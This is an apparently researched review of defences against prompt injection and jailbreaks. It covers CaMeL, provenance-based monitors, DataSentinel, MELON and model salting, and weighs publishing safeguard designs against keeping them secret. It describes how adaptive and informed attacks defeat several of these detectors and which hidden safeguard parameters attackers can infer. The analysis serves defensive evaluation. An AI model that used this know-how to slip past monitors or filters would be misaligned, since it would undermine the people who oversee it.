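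CaMeL's 0% task completion on AgentDyn is close to a worst case, because every task in AgentDyn requires the agent to change its plan and follow some helpful instruction it encounters, such as a checkout page's request to log in. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks need replanning, so AgentDojo probably makes CaMeL look more practical than it would be for open-ended work. CaMeL's attack success rate on AgentDyn was also 0%, but this is weak evidence of security because the agent completed no tasks.

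Li and colleagues see more promise in MetaSecAlign, the model trained to resist prompt injection. It completed 55% of the tasks, and attacks on it succeeded 9% of the time. But Li and colleagues used a generic attack, and the same model almost always failed against the adaptive search in *The Attacker Moves Second*.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder still to plan for. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL for these agents. The plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about 5 on AgentDojo, because the planner had to prepare for many possible screens. On 109 tasks from Claude Sonnet 4.5's test set, at least one of five plans succeeded 57% of the time, but a single plan succeeded only 28% of the time. Misleading content on the screen could also steer the agent into a harmful branch of its own plan, and the extra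 checks tested in the paper didn't reliably prevent this. Policies help little here because a click at a given point on the screen could trigger any action.

Garby and colleagues reduced the loss of usefulness by letting the planner approve specific uses of untrusted data before it had seen any. Their agent completed 31 to 36 of the 48 banking runs with its rules switched on. Both successful attacks relied on such an approval, so the approvals also added some risk.

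### A proved boundary and a measured defence

CaMeL's planner never reads untrusted text. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026) lets the model read it but not decide which actions to take. The design keeps its limits on actions separate from its defence of the model's answers. Shkolnikov can prove that the limits hold, but how well the defence works can only be measured by testing.

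Each input has a rank that depends on where it came from. The operator's instructions rank highest, followed by the user's request, documents and web pages. Anything that combines several inputs takes the lowest rank among them. A monitor written in ordinary code takes the task from the highest-ranked instruction and allows an external action only if the inputs that control the action rank high enough. A web page therefore can't authorise a payment, whatever text it contains.

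The number of ranks is finite, so Shkolnikov could check the rules exhaustively. In 8,729 configurations of inputs, no low-ranked input changed the task or authorised an action. Combining inputs never raises their rank, so the result also holds for longer chains of inputs. The proof applies to any model, even a malicious one, as long as the ranks are correct and nobody has tampered with the monitor.

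The proof doesn't cover what the model writes. In one case, an injected instruction led the system to answer a request for a summary with a haiku. To make this less likely, the model first rewrites lower-ranked text as plain statements without commands, and the system then marks each block of text with its rank. On new examples with Gemma 4 26B, these steps raised the share of injections resisted from 27% to 94%. Shkolnikov reports a quality loss of about 4% on harmless tasks, but this is a drop from 23 to 22 successes out of 30, so the true loss is very uncertain.

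Shkolnikov then tested the system against four kinds of adaptive attacker, all driven by the larger Gemma 4 31B, with 30 scenarios each and a budget of ten. Two had white-box access, including an insider with a replica of the rewriting step. A third saw only the system's answers, and a fourth coordinated injections across several kinds of input. The insider and the attacker that saw only answers each succeeded in 4 of 30 scenarios, so the system resisted 87% of each one's attacks. The coordinated attacker never succeeded. Across all the attackers, none of 12 attempts to trigger an action worked.

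Confidence in the boundary rests on the proof, because 0 out of 12 alone would be weak evidence, compatible with a true success rate of up to about 22%. The 87% figure has no such proof, and there are reasons to think it is too high. The insider did no better than an attacker with much less information, and the coordinated attacker did worse despite having more options. These results resemble the warning signs from image research, although with 30 scenarios they could be due to chance. The attacker that saw only answers was also told by a judge which attempts had worked, so it had more feedback than an ordinary user. Shkolnikov designed both the defence and the test, and calls a defence that its own designers couldn't break "only a floor".

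A developer could reasonably rely on the proof to keep a web page from triggering payments, while treating the agent's summaries with more caution. The boundary doesn't help if a person reads a manipulated summary and makes the payment themselves.

### Why jailbreaks are harder to stop with code

Both designs work because a program can track where a piece of text came from without interpreting it. That helps against prompt injection but not against jailbreaks, where the attacker is the user. If a user asks CaMeL for malware, the planner receives the request as trusted input, and every label is correct. The model may still refuse, but that depends on its training.

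A rule written in code to block jailbreaks would need to define harmful content, and whether content is harmful depends on its meaning. *LLM Censorship* (2023) argues that filtering a model's outputs by meaning can't work perfectly, because models can follow users' instructions about how to answer. It also shows that the problem can be undecidable, meaning that no program could decide every case correctly. Even a filter that judged each answer correctly would miss harm that arises only when someone combines several acceptable answers. A filter that stops most harmful answers can still prevent a lot of misuse, but developers have to measure how well it works, as with the other learned safeguards.

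Fixed rules in code can limit the damage from a successful jailbreak. A program can prevent an agent from reaching outside networks, cap the number of requests from one account, or reserve a more capable model for customers whose identity the company has checked. Testers can test each of these rules directly because none requires a judgement about meaning. The rules are most useful when the harm requires the agent to act. If the harm lies in the answer itself, such as instructions for a weapon, there is no later tool call for a rule to block.

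## Does publishing a safeguard's design help attackers or defenders more?

In 1851 the American locksmith Alfred Charles Hobbs visited London for the Great Exhibition and picked two of Britain's most trusted locks. He opened a Chubb lock in about 25 minutes and a Bramah lock in about 51 hours over 16 days. The Bramah lock had been in the firm's shop window for decades, with an offer of 200 guineas to anyone who could open it. Some people complained that discussing such weaknesses in public would teach burglars to exploit them. An 1853 treatise based partly on Hobbs's papers replied that burglars already knew more than anyone could teach them, so silence mainly kept honest owners from learning that their locks were weak.

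People now have the same argument about AI safeguards. A developer can describe a classifier in detail without releasing a prompt that gets past it, just as someone can publish how a lock works without publishing how to pick it.

### The case for openness

*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) compares today's arguments for secrecy in AI with those that software companies made for decades. AI companies generally prefer to hide how they collect data and train their models. The usual justifications are that disclosure would give away trade secrets, make misuse easier and slow companies down in a fast-moving market.

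Hall and colleagues concede that secrecy can work in a narrow sense. If a developer builds in the best available protections and then hides the design, attackers have to work out the design before they can look for flaws. But developers who rely on secrecy can become overconfident, and secrecy keeps out people who would have found and reported flaws. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2004), in *The Non-Security of Secrecy*, recalls that software companies used to deny that bugs existed and didn't bother to fix them until researchers began to publish them routinely.

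Cryptographers have gone furthest towards openness. NIST chooses encryption standards through public competitions, and entrants must publish their full designs. Researchers who broke one encryption scheme could therefore report at once that their attack also worked on SIKE, a leading candidate for protecting data against quantum computers. Companies can rely on the widely used algorithms that survive this process and still keep the overall design of their products secret, as many do.

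Hall and colleagues think AI is repeating the early history of computer security, when companies often threatened people who reported flaws. The terms of service of many prominent AI tools still prohibit or discourage the work needed to find flaws.

### The case for secrecy

In June 2004 the US Department of Homeland Security asked regulators to keep reports of network outages secret, because it feared the reports would give terrorists a "virtual road map" to critical infrastructure. Schneier disagreed, but the department had a point. Telephone companies already knew about their own outages, so attackers might have learned more from publication than the people responsible for repairs did.

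There is also evidence that disclosure can speed up attacks. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) compared software flaws that researchers disclosed in full with flaws they disclosed in a more limited way. After full disclosure, attacks spread faster and reached more targets, and the risk of a first attack was higher. Publishing a safeguard's design saves attackers less work than publishing a flaw, so its effect is probably smaller.

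Defenders also have to act quickly to benefit from disclosure. *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* cites earlier research in which the total number of exploits grew roughly with the square root of the time since disclosure. On that curve, half of the exploits in the first four months happen in the first month, so a fix that takes a month comes too late to prevent them.

One argument for secrecy is stronger for AI than for ordinary software. Hall and colleagues note that many AI systems depend on a metric, and that people start to game a metric once they know it has consequences. For example, if a developer reveals that its monitor flags any account with more than 20 refused requests in a day, people who misuse the system can stop at 20. Hall and colleagues know of no good equivalent in computer security, where publishing how a system works doesn't in itself make it less useful. But they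 also point out that outsiders can't fully understand a system if the developer hides its metrics.

A company may also want secrecy for reasons unrelated to safety. Swire's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* distinguishes keeping secrets to stop attackers from keeping them to beat competitors. A developer that calls a classifier's design too dangerous to publish may be right, but it would have a reason to say so even if publishing the design would only help competitors.

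### Who finds the flaw first?

Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, treat the question as a game between researchers, who report the flaws they find, and attackers, who exploit or sell them. Anyone can examine an open system at no cost. Examining a closed system costs something, such as the time needed to work out its design or the legal risk of trying. If n people examine the same system, the probability that person i is the first to find a flaw is

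pᵢ = w(sᵢ) / (w(s₁) + … + w(sₙ)).

Here sᵢ is the person's skill, and the function w turns skill into a weight. Two equally skilled people each have an even chance of being first. Someone with three times the weight of a single rival is first 75% of the time. Park and Park give researchers and attackers the same range of skills, so the two groups differ only in how much they gain from finding a flaw.

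Suppose an attacker and a researcher are equally skilled, finding a flaw is worth 100 to the attacker and 20 to the researcher, and examining a closed system costs each of them 15.

| | Attacker | Researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Value of finding the flaw first | 100 | 20 |
| Value of an even chance | 50 | 10 |
| Expected gain from the open system | 50 | 10 |
| Expected gain from the closed system | 35 | −5 |

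Only the attacker examines the closed system, so the attacker is sure to find the flaw first. If the attacker and the researcher both examine the open system, the researcher finds it first half of the time. With four more researchers, the attacker would be first only one time in six. Each researcher would still expect to gain about 3.3, so they would have a reason to take part.

In the full model, people also choose which system to examine. If the two systems are equally valuable, the attacker can gain 85 by examining the closed one without competition, compared with 50 for competing over the open one. The researcher then has the open system to themselves and gains 20. This is an equilibrium, because neither could do better by switching, and each finds the flaw in the system they examine.

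Park and Park prove that a similar pattern holds for many people and many systems, even when skills and rewards vary and nobody knows who else is looking. Once enough people might search, researchers are more likely to find a flaw first in any open system than in any closed one, and the reverse is true for attackers. The proof assumes that very large rewards are more common among attackers than among researchers.

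The number of searchers needed depends heavily on how much more attackers have to gain than researchers. Park and Park calculated this number for cases where one searcher in five is malicious. When attackers' rewards were on average twice as large as researchers', 6 to 28 potential searchers were enough, depending on the other assumptions. When attackers' rewards were only about 5% larger, the number ranged from 15 to 4,303. These are deliberately cautious upper limits, so fewer searchers may be enough.

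### What the result depends on

The result can reverse if researchers have more to gain than attackers. Suppose the attacker is a bored user who values a jailbreak at only 10. Examining the closed system would cost this user 15, so they would lose money even if they were certain to succeed. A researcher working alone would gain 5. Only the researcher would therefore examine the closed system, whereas both would examine an open one. Many people who try to jailbreak a chatbot may be more like this user than like a professional criminal. But the attackers developers worry about most, such as someone seeking help with a weapon, probably have much more to gain.

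Secrecy can also protect a system by sending attackers elsewhere. If examining the closed system costs 60, an attacker gains at most 40 from it, which is less than the expected gain of 50 from competing for the open system's flaw. For this reason, Park and Park's theorem for two people excludes cases where the cost is more than half of what the flaw is worth to an attacker. Sending attackers elsewhere may help the owner of the closed system, but it doesn't help the owner of the open one.

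Park and Park assume that open systems cost nothing to examine. Their results require this to be true for at least some researchers, however few. If everyone faces even a small cost, the proof for very large numbers of searchers may fail, although Park and Park expect the result to hold for realistic numbers. The assumption matters for AI safeguards because a thorough automated attack can take tens of thousands of queries. If examining the open system costs 12, the researcher with an even chance expects to lose 2 and stays away, even though the design is public.

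A developer can also encourage researchers without publishing its design. In the original example, a researcher with an even chance of success against the closed system would find it worth trying if a bounty raised the reward from 20 to more than 30. Free queries or a promise not to sue would have the same effect if they cut the researcher's cost from 15 to less than 10. Park and Park count bounties and legal protection as forms of openness, so their result supports welcoming researchers in general more than it supports publishing any particular document. Their model also assumes that researchers and attackers face the same cost, so it doesn't cover a developer that lowers the cost for chosen researchers alone by showing them its design.

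The model also doesn't cover what happens after someone finds the flaw. Park and Park count a researcher's discovery as a success because they assume that researchers disclose flaws and try to get them fixed. They acknowledge that AI tools are now finding software flaws faster than human developers can repair them, and argue that this would strengthen their result. For example, researchers might expect less benefit from reporting flaws that nobody fixes, and so become even less willing to do the work of examining closed systems.

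That may be right about who searches, but a bigger problem is that finding a flaw first doesn't matter much if nobody fixes it after the researcher reports it. Cheap AI tools could also weaken the result by lowering the cost of examining closed systems. If the cost in the example fell from 15 to 5, the researcher would expect to gain 5 and would examine the closed system too.

### When secrecy slows both sides equally

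Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, reached a more neutral conclusion in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002). He started from a pattern engineers had observed in large programs. After testers spend t hours finding and removing bugs, the program's failure rate is roughly K/t, where K depends on the quality of the original code. With K = 1, a program needs about 10,000 hours of testing before it runs for an average of 10,000 hours between failures.

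Suppose secrecy makes every flaw λ times harder to find. Attackers then take λ times as long to find the flaws that testers missed, which would reduce the failure rate from K/t to K/(λt). But if the testers worked under the same secrecy, their t hours of testing were only as effective as t/λ hours without it. The failure rate is therefore K/(λ × t/λ), which is K/t again. The extra flaws that testers miss cancel out the extra time attackers need, so secrecy makes no difference overall.

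This works only if testers and attackers face the same obstacle. If testers can see the design and attackers can't, the failure rate stays at K/(λt) and secrecy helps. Anderson thought this advantage would soon disappear for commercial software, because tens of thousands of outside users would test a product after a few dozen insiders had finished. AI safeguards may be different because, although many people try to get past them, company teams and invited experts probably do much of the testing that leads to repairs.

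Anderson's formula gives a rough estimate of how much extra testing publication must attract to help defenders more than attackers. The well-meaning testing it adds has to exceed (λ − 1) × t, where t is the time insiders with full access have spent testing the safeguard and λ is the factor by which secrecy slows attackers. If insiders test for 10,000 hours and secrecy makes attacks take ten times as long, publication has to attract another 90,000 hours of testing to break even. If secrecy makes attacks take only 20% longer, 2,000 hours is enough. Developers therefore need to know how much secrecy slows attackers, and whether publication would attract skilled testers or only people who read the design.

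Some evidence supports Anderson's neutral result. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found no significant difference between open-source and closed-source software in the number or severity of flaws.

Anderson didn't think openness would always help attackers and defenders equally in real systems, and much of his paper is about what upsets the balance. One factor is how companies respond to bug reports. His team found that security companies often kept quiet about bugs and released a fix only when publicity forced them to. One company had nine months to fix a flaw before his team published it, and spent all nine arguing about which department was to blame. An earlier study found that IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe operating system the eighth time someone reported them. Such delays strengthen the case for openness, because the threat of publication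 gives companies a deadline.

Attackers benefit more instead when a system has a very large number of rare flaws. Anderson imagines a program with a million bugs, each of which would take an average of a billion hours to find. An attacker needs only one bug and finds one after about 1,000 hours. A defender who works for a million hours finds about 1,000 bugs, but has only about a 0.1% chance of finding the attacker's bug. Publishing the program wouldn't help much, since no realistic number of volunteers could find all the bugs.

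Jailbreaks may resemble this case, because people can phrase a harmful request in countless ways. Defenders will always be far behind if each fix blocks only the reported prompt, but a report is much more useful if the fix blocks a whole family of prompts. The value of openness therefore depends partly on how well fixes generalise. Developers can test this by attacking a repaired safeguard with new prompts of the same kind.

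### When attackers can try again

Computer scientists often say that "there is no security through obscurity", while soldiers learn that "loose lips sink ships". In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), the law professor Peter Swire tried to explain why each could be right. He asked whether a disclosure's help to attackers would be high or low, asked the same about its help to defenders, and named each of the four combinations.

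| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

An army's defence plan belongs in the military category because only its own soldiers need it, and their commanders can order them to carry it out. Publication makes more sense when many strangers depend on a system and nobody can reach them privately or make them install a fix. A jailbreak that works against several companies' models fits the information-sharing category, because other developers need to know about it but publication would also help attackers. A developer could send it to the other companies first.

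Swire also explains why secrecy tends to protect an army better than a computer program. A hidden trap may work on the first soldier who meets it, but attackers can easily probe a firewall thousands of times and learn from each attempt. Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), a blog review of the article, describes a variable L for how much an attacker learns from each attack. A secret stops being useful sooner when L is higher.

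The security researcher Dave Aitel objected that people can attack any program as often as they like on their own copy. Swire replied, as quoted in Aitel's *Re: Security & Obscurity* (2004), that they can't if the program runs on someone else's computer and they don't have continuous access. Most of the best AI models run on the company's computers, so users never receive a copy of the safeguard, and the company can close an account that makes too many suspicious requests. That should slow attackers down, but they may not need many attempts. The automated search in *The Attacker Moves Second* often succeeded within a few dozen queries.

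Swire wrote on Shostack's blog that surveillance was the clearest case for secrecy, although he agreed that L is often hard to estimate. Someone who doesn't know whether a phone is tapped learns little by making a call. A monitor that silently flags conversations for later review has a similar advantage over a filter that refuses requests immediately, because the attacker gets no refusal to learn from. Honest testers would have the same difficulty unless the developer showed them what the monitor had flagged.

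### Pavlovic's partial defence of obscurity

In *Gaming security by obscurity*, Pavlovic (2011) questions the assumption that attackers will find every attack that exists. Modern cryptographers accept that attackers have limited computing power, but usually treat their ingenuity as unlimited. A real attacker who has the complete design still has to find a weakness and work out how to exploit it.

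Pavlovic distinguishes between hiding a key and hiding a system's design. Programs are much harder to hide than messages, because an encrypted message only has to stay unreadable until someone uses the key, while a disguised program also has to keep working. Theorists have proved that some programs inevitably reveal their own code. Pavlovic therefore expects attackers to reverse engineer systems, working out the design from the finished product.

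Obscurity can still be useful against people who won't make that effort. A child-proof lock has no key and protects toddlers only because they don't understand the mechanism. Copy protection on DVDs similarly relied on obscurity, because every disc had to contain the key that would play it. Most viewers never looked for the key, but any computer fast enough to play a DVD could find it in 18 seconds by trying every possibility. AI developers also face both casual and determined attackers.

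Pavlovic's more ambitious proposal is to build systems that are hard to invent attacks against even when everyone can read the design. He measures this difficulty by the number of computing steps needed to derive an attack from a description of the system. His extreme example is a code that someone could break only by proving that P is not equal to NP, an open problem in mathematics. Most computer scientists believe such a proof exists, so an attack probably exists too, but nobody knows how to find it.

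This kind of protection lasts only as long as the problem stays hard to solve, and automated attackers may shorten that time. Anthropic's automated red team, Anvil, has found one kind of weakness with a tiny fraction of the requests that human experts needed. A program might soon need only an afternoon to understand a design that would once have taken a skilled person months.

Pavlovic also argues that defenders should study their attackers. Attackers trying to get in need only one weak point, so defenders have to protect every point. Once attackers are inside a system that defenders can observe, the attackers have to hide every sign of their presence, because defenders need to notice only one. Defenders can exploit this by leaving a tempting but harmless target and watching what attackers do. This requires some secrecy, because the trap won't work if attackers can recognise it.

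### Does the argument carry over to AI?

Openness helps only if defenders can act on what they learn. Zingg and colleagues argue that acting on it is much harder for language models than for ordinary software. They studied models whose weights, training data and training methods are all public, which reveals much more than a description of a safeguard would. But their main points about repair and recall also help in deciding what to publish about safeguards.

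Programmers can often repair software by changing a few lines of code and sending out an update. A weakness in a model is harder to fix, because retraining the whole model is expensive, and quicker methods are unreliable and sometimes only hide the problem. A filter or probe outside the model is usually easier to replace. Whether publishing a safeguard's design helps attackers or defenders more therefore depends on the type of safeguard and on where the model runs.

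| | Ordinary software | Safeguard outside a hosted model | Safeguard on a downloadable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing a flaw | Often a few lines of code | Update a filter, probe or rule | Retrain the model, or add a filter that users can remove |
| Who gets the fix | Users who install it | Everyone, because the company controls the system | Only users who choose to install it |
| Who is at risk without it | Mainly those running the software and their customers | Often people who never used the model | Often people who never used the model |

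The last row is about people's incentives. A business installs a security update because it doesn't want criminals to break into its computers, but someone using a jailbroken model to harm others has good reason to keep the old version. If the model is downloadable, the developer can't take it back. A company that hosts its own model can replace the weak version for everyone, so the argument for openness is much stronger for hosted models, at least for safeguards that the company can fix quickly.

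Zingg and colleagues start from the same premise as Park and Park, that attackers have more to gain from finding a flaw, but reach nearly the opposite conclusion. Park and Park think this makes attackers more willing to do the work of examining closed systems, so openness helps by bringing in researchers. Zingg and colleagues think finding flaws in a model now depends mainly on paying for enough computing power. Since attackers benefit directly, they may be willing to pay more, and an open model gives them more to work with. Zingg and colleagues conclude that for current language models "the scale tips in favor of the adversary".

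The disagreement is mostly about whether developers fix the flaws that researchers report. If they reliably do, it matters a lot whether a researcher or an attacker finds a flaw first. Otherwise, attackers can still find the flaw after it is reported, and publishing the design may have made that easier. Developers can tell which case applies to them by measuring how long they take to fix reported flaws and how often a slightly different attack still works afterwards.

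Zingg and colleagues report that attacks developed with full access to one model sometimes work on other models, even unrelated ones. One company's openness may therefore create risks for others that had no say in the decision. But it can also help those companies defend their models, since much of what researchers know about protecting closed models came from experiments on open ones.

The evidence about safeguard designs in particular is thinner. Zingg and colleagues cite some evidence that access to a model's guardrails makes attacks more successful, and work in which attackers who knew how a developer filtered its training data could slip harmful data past the filter. Neither finding accounts for the flaws that researchers might find and report, so neither shows that publication does more harm than good. Zingg and colleagues reject the idea that open or closed models are always safer,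 and call for research to measure how much each kind of openness adds to the risk.

If a safeguard fails once and the model gives someone working instructions for a biological weapon, a perfect fix the next day won't take the instructions back. Park and Park's result concerns who finds a flaw first more than how many flaws people find. Suppose publishing a safeguard leads people to find 20 flaws in a year, and attackers are first to find 5 of them. If the developer keeps it secret, people find only 3, and attackers are first each time. Publishing lowers the attackers' share from 100% to 25% and leaves a stronger safeguard at the end of the year. But it also gives attackers five opportunities instead of three, which could matter more when the harm is irreversible.

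Park and Park would expect a smaller difference in total discoveries, because in their model someone almost always finds the closed system's flaw once enough people are looking. That seems more plausible for a popular chatbot than for a specialised safeguard that few people have the skill and desire to attack.

Publishing a design is also irreversible. Hall and colleagues describe how companies and governments once released "anonymised" data about people's films, schooling and census answers, confident that nobody could identify the individuals. Researchers then showed that people could be identified, which changed how organisations handle data, but nobody could withdraw what was already public. Similarly, a developer that keeps a safeguard's design secret can publish it later if secrecy turns out to be unhelpful, but it can't take the design back once attackers have seen it.

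This is a reason to begin with a small group of testers and widen access gradually, particularly for safeguards against irreversible harms. Security researchers do something similar when they find a flaw. They tell the developer privately, allow time for a repair, then publish. The delay needs a fixed end, or the developer may waste it, as the company in Anderson's example did for nine months. If the developer can't fix the flaw by then, publishing the full details could do more harm than good, but the developer can still tell the public that the weakness exists and restrict the model until the flaw is fixed.

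## Which parts of a safeguard can stay secret

Cryptographers who publish a whole cipher still keep the key secret. The key's owner can calculate how strong it is and easily replace it if it leaks. A random 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so an attacker who tried a trillion a second would need about five billion billion years on average. Nobody can do a comparable calculation for a secret design, because nobody knows how long other people will take to work it out, and replacing a design can take months.

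*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) sets two conditions for anything a defender hides. It must be "easily replaceable", and attackers must not be able to learn anything about it by querying the system. Random choices that a safeguard makes afresh for each input can meet both conditions. A fixed random number that the safeguard adds to every output fails the second, because anyone who can predict the normal output can subtract it from the actual output to find the number.

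### What AI developers keep back

Much of what AI developers hide isn't like a key:

| What the developer hides | How easily the developer can replace it | How attackers might learn it |
|---|---|---|
| Random check phrase | At once, for every request | By guessing, which is hopeless if the phrase is long enough |
| Fresh random choices | At once, for every request | They can't learn the next choice from earlier ones |
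| Detection threshold | At once, but only within a narrow range | By seeing which requests get through |
| Training data | Slowly, by retraining | From a leak, or by seeing which attacks the safeguard recognises |
| Reason for a block | There is nothing to replace | By comparing similar requests |
| Signals that lead to a ban | Fairly quickly, if they are rules or limits | By losing accounts |

A threshold is a weaker secret than a key, even though it is also a single number that developers can change in seconds. Suppose a monitor gives scores from 0 to 1, and only thresholds between 0.40 and 0.60 keep the rates of missed attacks and false refusals acceptable. To two decimal places, that leaves 21 possible values. An attacker who could calculate scores on a copy of the monitor would need about five requests to find the one in use. Changing the threshold also affects how well the monitor works,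 which is not a problem when replacing a key.

The signals that trigger a ban are better candidates for secrecy, because an attacker who tests them can lose an account and gets feedback late. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for companies that build on its models, an organisation whose GPT-5 requests repeatedly reach high risk levels gets an error and a warning email. If such requests continue, usually for seven days, the organisation loses access. OpenAI also warns that its criteria may change. For cybersecurity, it may suspend access when suspicious activity "exceeds defined thresholds", which discloses that limits exist but not what they are.

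The warning email gives attackers a hint that they are close to the limit, but it also lets an honest business stop a customer who is causing trouble, which is probably worth the hint. Secret signals can lead to mistakes that users can't easily understand or avoid, so users need a way to appeal, like the one OpenAI offers for permanent account closures.

Hiding the reason for a block slows down attackers, but it leaves testers with just as little information. OpenAI shows some users only a general message that a request needs additional safety checks. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes rerouting high-risk GPT-5.3-Codex traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2. A tester who didn't know about the switch might blame a weak attack for a poor answer that GPT-5.2 had written.

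### A secret phrase that attackers didn't need to know

*DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) detects prompt injection using a secret that looks like a proper key. Before an application uses an untrusted document, a separate language model receives the document with an instruction to repeat a secret random string and ignore the text that follows. If the document is harmless, the model repeats the string. If the document contains an injected instruction, the model tends to follow that instead, and the missing string reveals the attack. Liu and colleagues trained the model to be especially likely to follow injected instructions, which should make the detector more sensitive.

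They assumed that attackers knew everything except the string, in line with Kerckhoffs's principle. Their strings had seven characters, which allows about 8 billion possibilities even if they use only capital letters. In their main tests, the detector flagged almost no clean text and missed at most 7% of attacks.

Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM*, traced the flaw to the design, which puts the secret string and the untrusted document in the same prompt. Injected text can therefore influence what the model does with the string even if the attacker never learns it. Their attack reduced the detection rate to as little as 1.5%, without gradients or automated search. Training the model to be easy to distract had made the attack easier.

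The figure of 8 billion is correct, but it measures only how hard the string is to guess. Making the string ten times longer or changing it every second wouldn't fix the flaw. A developer who calculates the strength of a key also needs evidence that attackers can't bypass it.

*The Attacker Moves Second* reports that reinforcement learning also got past Data Sentinel in every case. The application performed the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy, about the same as with no detector. The attack program had been given the method section of the *DataSentinel* paper, and the study has no matching figure for an attacker without it. The program's score also depended on how likely the detector was to repeat the secret string. Real attackers wouldn't have that score, but they could get a similar one by running their own copy of the detector with a string they chose.

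### MELON with and without secrecy

*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) hides part of the design instead. MELON runs an AI agent twice, once with the user's request and once with a neutral one, such as a request for a summary. Both runs use the same files and web pages. Suppose a user asks when a meeting starts, and both runs try to email the user's bank details to a stranger. The second run didn't include the user's question, so the instruction to send the email must have come from something the agent read, and MELON stops the agent.

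The second run roughly doubles the cost of using the model. In the original tests with Llama-3.3-70B, MELON reduced the average attack success rate from 28.5% to 1.3%.

*The Attacker Moves Second* tested MELON on the same model with an automated search. Without MELON, the search succeeded in every scenario. With MELON, it succeeded in 76% of scenarios when it was given no information about the safeguard, and in 95% when it was given the paper and the code. MELON therefore blocked 24% of attempts with secrecy and 5% without, so secrecy accounted for about four-fifths of the protection. The benchmark subset had 80 scenarios, so the 5% is only four scenarios, and the search might have failed on those by chance.

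Like a key, the neutral request is easy to replace. Zhu and colleagues tried five versions on GPT-4o, and the attack success rate stayed between 0.95% and 1.43%. But keeping the wording secret and changing it often would probably do little against an informed attacker, who mainly exploits the fact that the second run lacks the user's request, which is true of every version.

Zhu and colleagues also tried to calculate how strong a version of MELON with many neutral requests would be. It averages how similar the agent's action is to the actions in n separate runs, and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold θ. If the expected similarity during an attack is μ, and μ is above θ, then

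chance of missing the attack ≤ exp(−2n(μ − θ)²).

With μ = 0.7, θ = 0.5 and 100 independent runs, the limit on the chance of missing an attack is about 0.03%. But the formula covers only random variation between runs. It treats μ as fixed, and an attacker who knows the design can choose attacks that lower it. If μ falls to 0.3, the same formula limits the chance of *catching* the attack to about 0.03%, and extra runs make a miss even more likely.

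### Publish both numbers

The MELON result suggests that anyone testing a safeguard that relies on secrecy should measure the attack success rate with and without the attacker knowing the design, and publish both. The informed attacker should know everything except genuine keys.

The two tests should otherwise be identical, with the same goals, budget and search method. A standard attack from the benchmark succeeded against MELON 23% of the time on Llama-3.3-70B. The informed search's success rate was 72 percentage points higher, but most of that gap was due to the stronger search rather than the attacker's knowledge.

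The difference estimates how much protection the developer would lose if the design leaked. For MELON it is 19 points, and the choice of 80 scenarios alone creates a margin of error of about 10 points either way. The estimate also comes from one model, and for three others the study gives only a single figure each, between 71% and 89%.

A small difference between the two rates can mean that a safeguard hardly works against either kind of attack. A safeguard that lets through 98% of uninformed attacks and 99% of informed ones has a difference of only one percentage point, but it stops almost nothing. One that lets through 10% and 30% depends much more on secrecy but is far stronger. The success rate of informed attacks therefore matters most for deciding whether to release a model.

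Carlini and colleagues would leave out the figure for uninformed attackers. They see no justification for studying attackers who are unaware of a defence, and call resistance to them "an absolute bare-minimum". They are right that such resistance is little evidence of a defence's strength, but a developer who accepts the drawbacks of secrecy still needs to know how much protection it adds.

If a share q of attackers know the design, MELON's expected attack success rate is 76% plus 19q percentage points. With one informed attacker in ten, that is about 78%. But q can jump to nearly 1 as soon as someone publishes the design, so a developer shouldn't treat today's average as a forecast.

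Tests with human attackers need both numbers too. The people who attacked MELON in the study's competition produced 69 successful injections without knowing which safeguards they might be facing. The study recommends that companies give human testers details of every safeguard in the system.

### Making each copy different

Developers can also vary the copies of a model so that an attack on one doesn't work on the others. Password systems do something similar by adding a different random value, called a salt, to each password before scrambling it. The salt doesn't have to be secret, because even attackers who know it can't prepare one table of scrambled passwords and use it against every account.

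Vörös's *Locking it down* describes a version for language models that the security company Sophos presented in 2025. Many companies build products on the same model, so one jailbreak may work on all of those products. "Salting" retrains the model slightly to change the activation pattern linked to refusals, but the model still refuses harmful requests.

Vörös tested 300 jailbreaks that worked on the original LLaMA-2-7B and 300 that worked on the original Vicuna-7B. After salting, 2.75% still worked on LLaMA-2-7B and 1.35% on Vicuna-7B. When LLaMA-2-7B was given ordinary retraining or changed system instructions instead, about 40–60% still worked. Salting had no clear effect on scores in a general knowledge test.

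The company that developed the method ran this test, using small models from 2023. The bigger limitation is that all the jailbreaks were designed for the unsalted models. Vörös reports no attack designed for a salted copy, so the test provides no evidence that salting withstands an informed attacker.

It is also unclear whether salted copies differ much from each other. The training pushes the model away from its original refusal pattern, and Vörös suggests it effectively reverses that pattern. If it does the same to every copy, an attack that works on one copy might work on all of them.

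An older system for image classifiers, *Sitatapatra* (Shumailov, Gao and colleagues, 2019), gives each copy its own key. In tests, one attack cut the accuracy of the copy it targeted from 91% to 7%, while a copy with a different key kept 61%. A stronger attack left the second copy with 12% accuracy, although a built-in detector flagged 96% of the altered images. The keys can also help a developer trace an attack to the copy it was developed on, but they don't stop an attacker who can examine a copy from defeating it.

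Variation mainly helps because it can stop a jailbreak for one copy of a model from working on the others. Suppose 1,000 businesses use the same model and it takes ten hours to find a jailbreak. Ten hours may be enough to attack every copy if they are identical, but the attacker needs 10,000 hours if the copies differ and no work carries over between them. Testers can check how much carries over by attacking several copies with full knowledge of how they are varied, then trying the jailbreaks they find on a copy they haven't seen.

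### Randomness, rate limits and test modes

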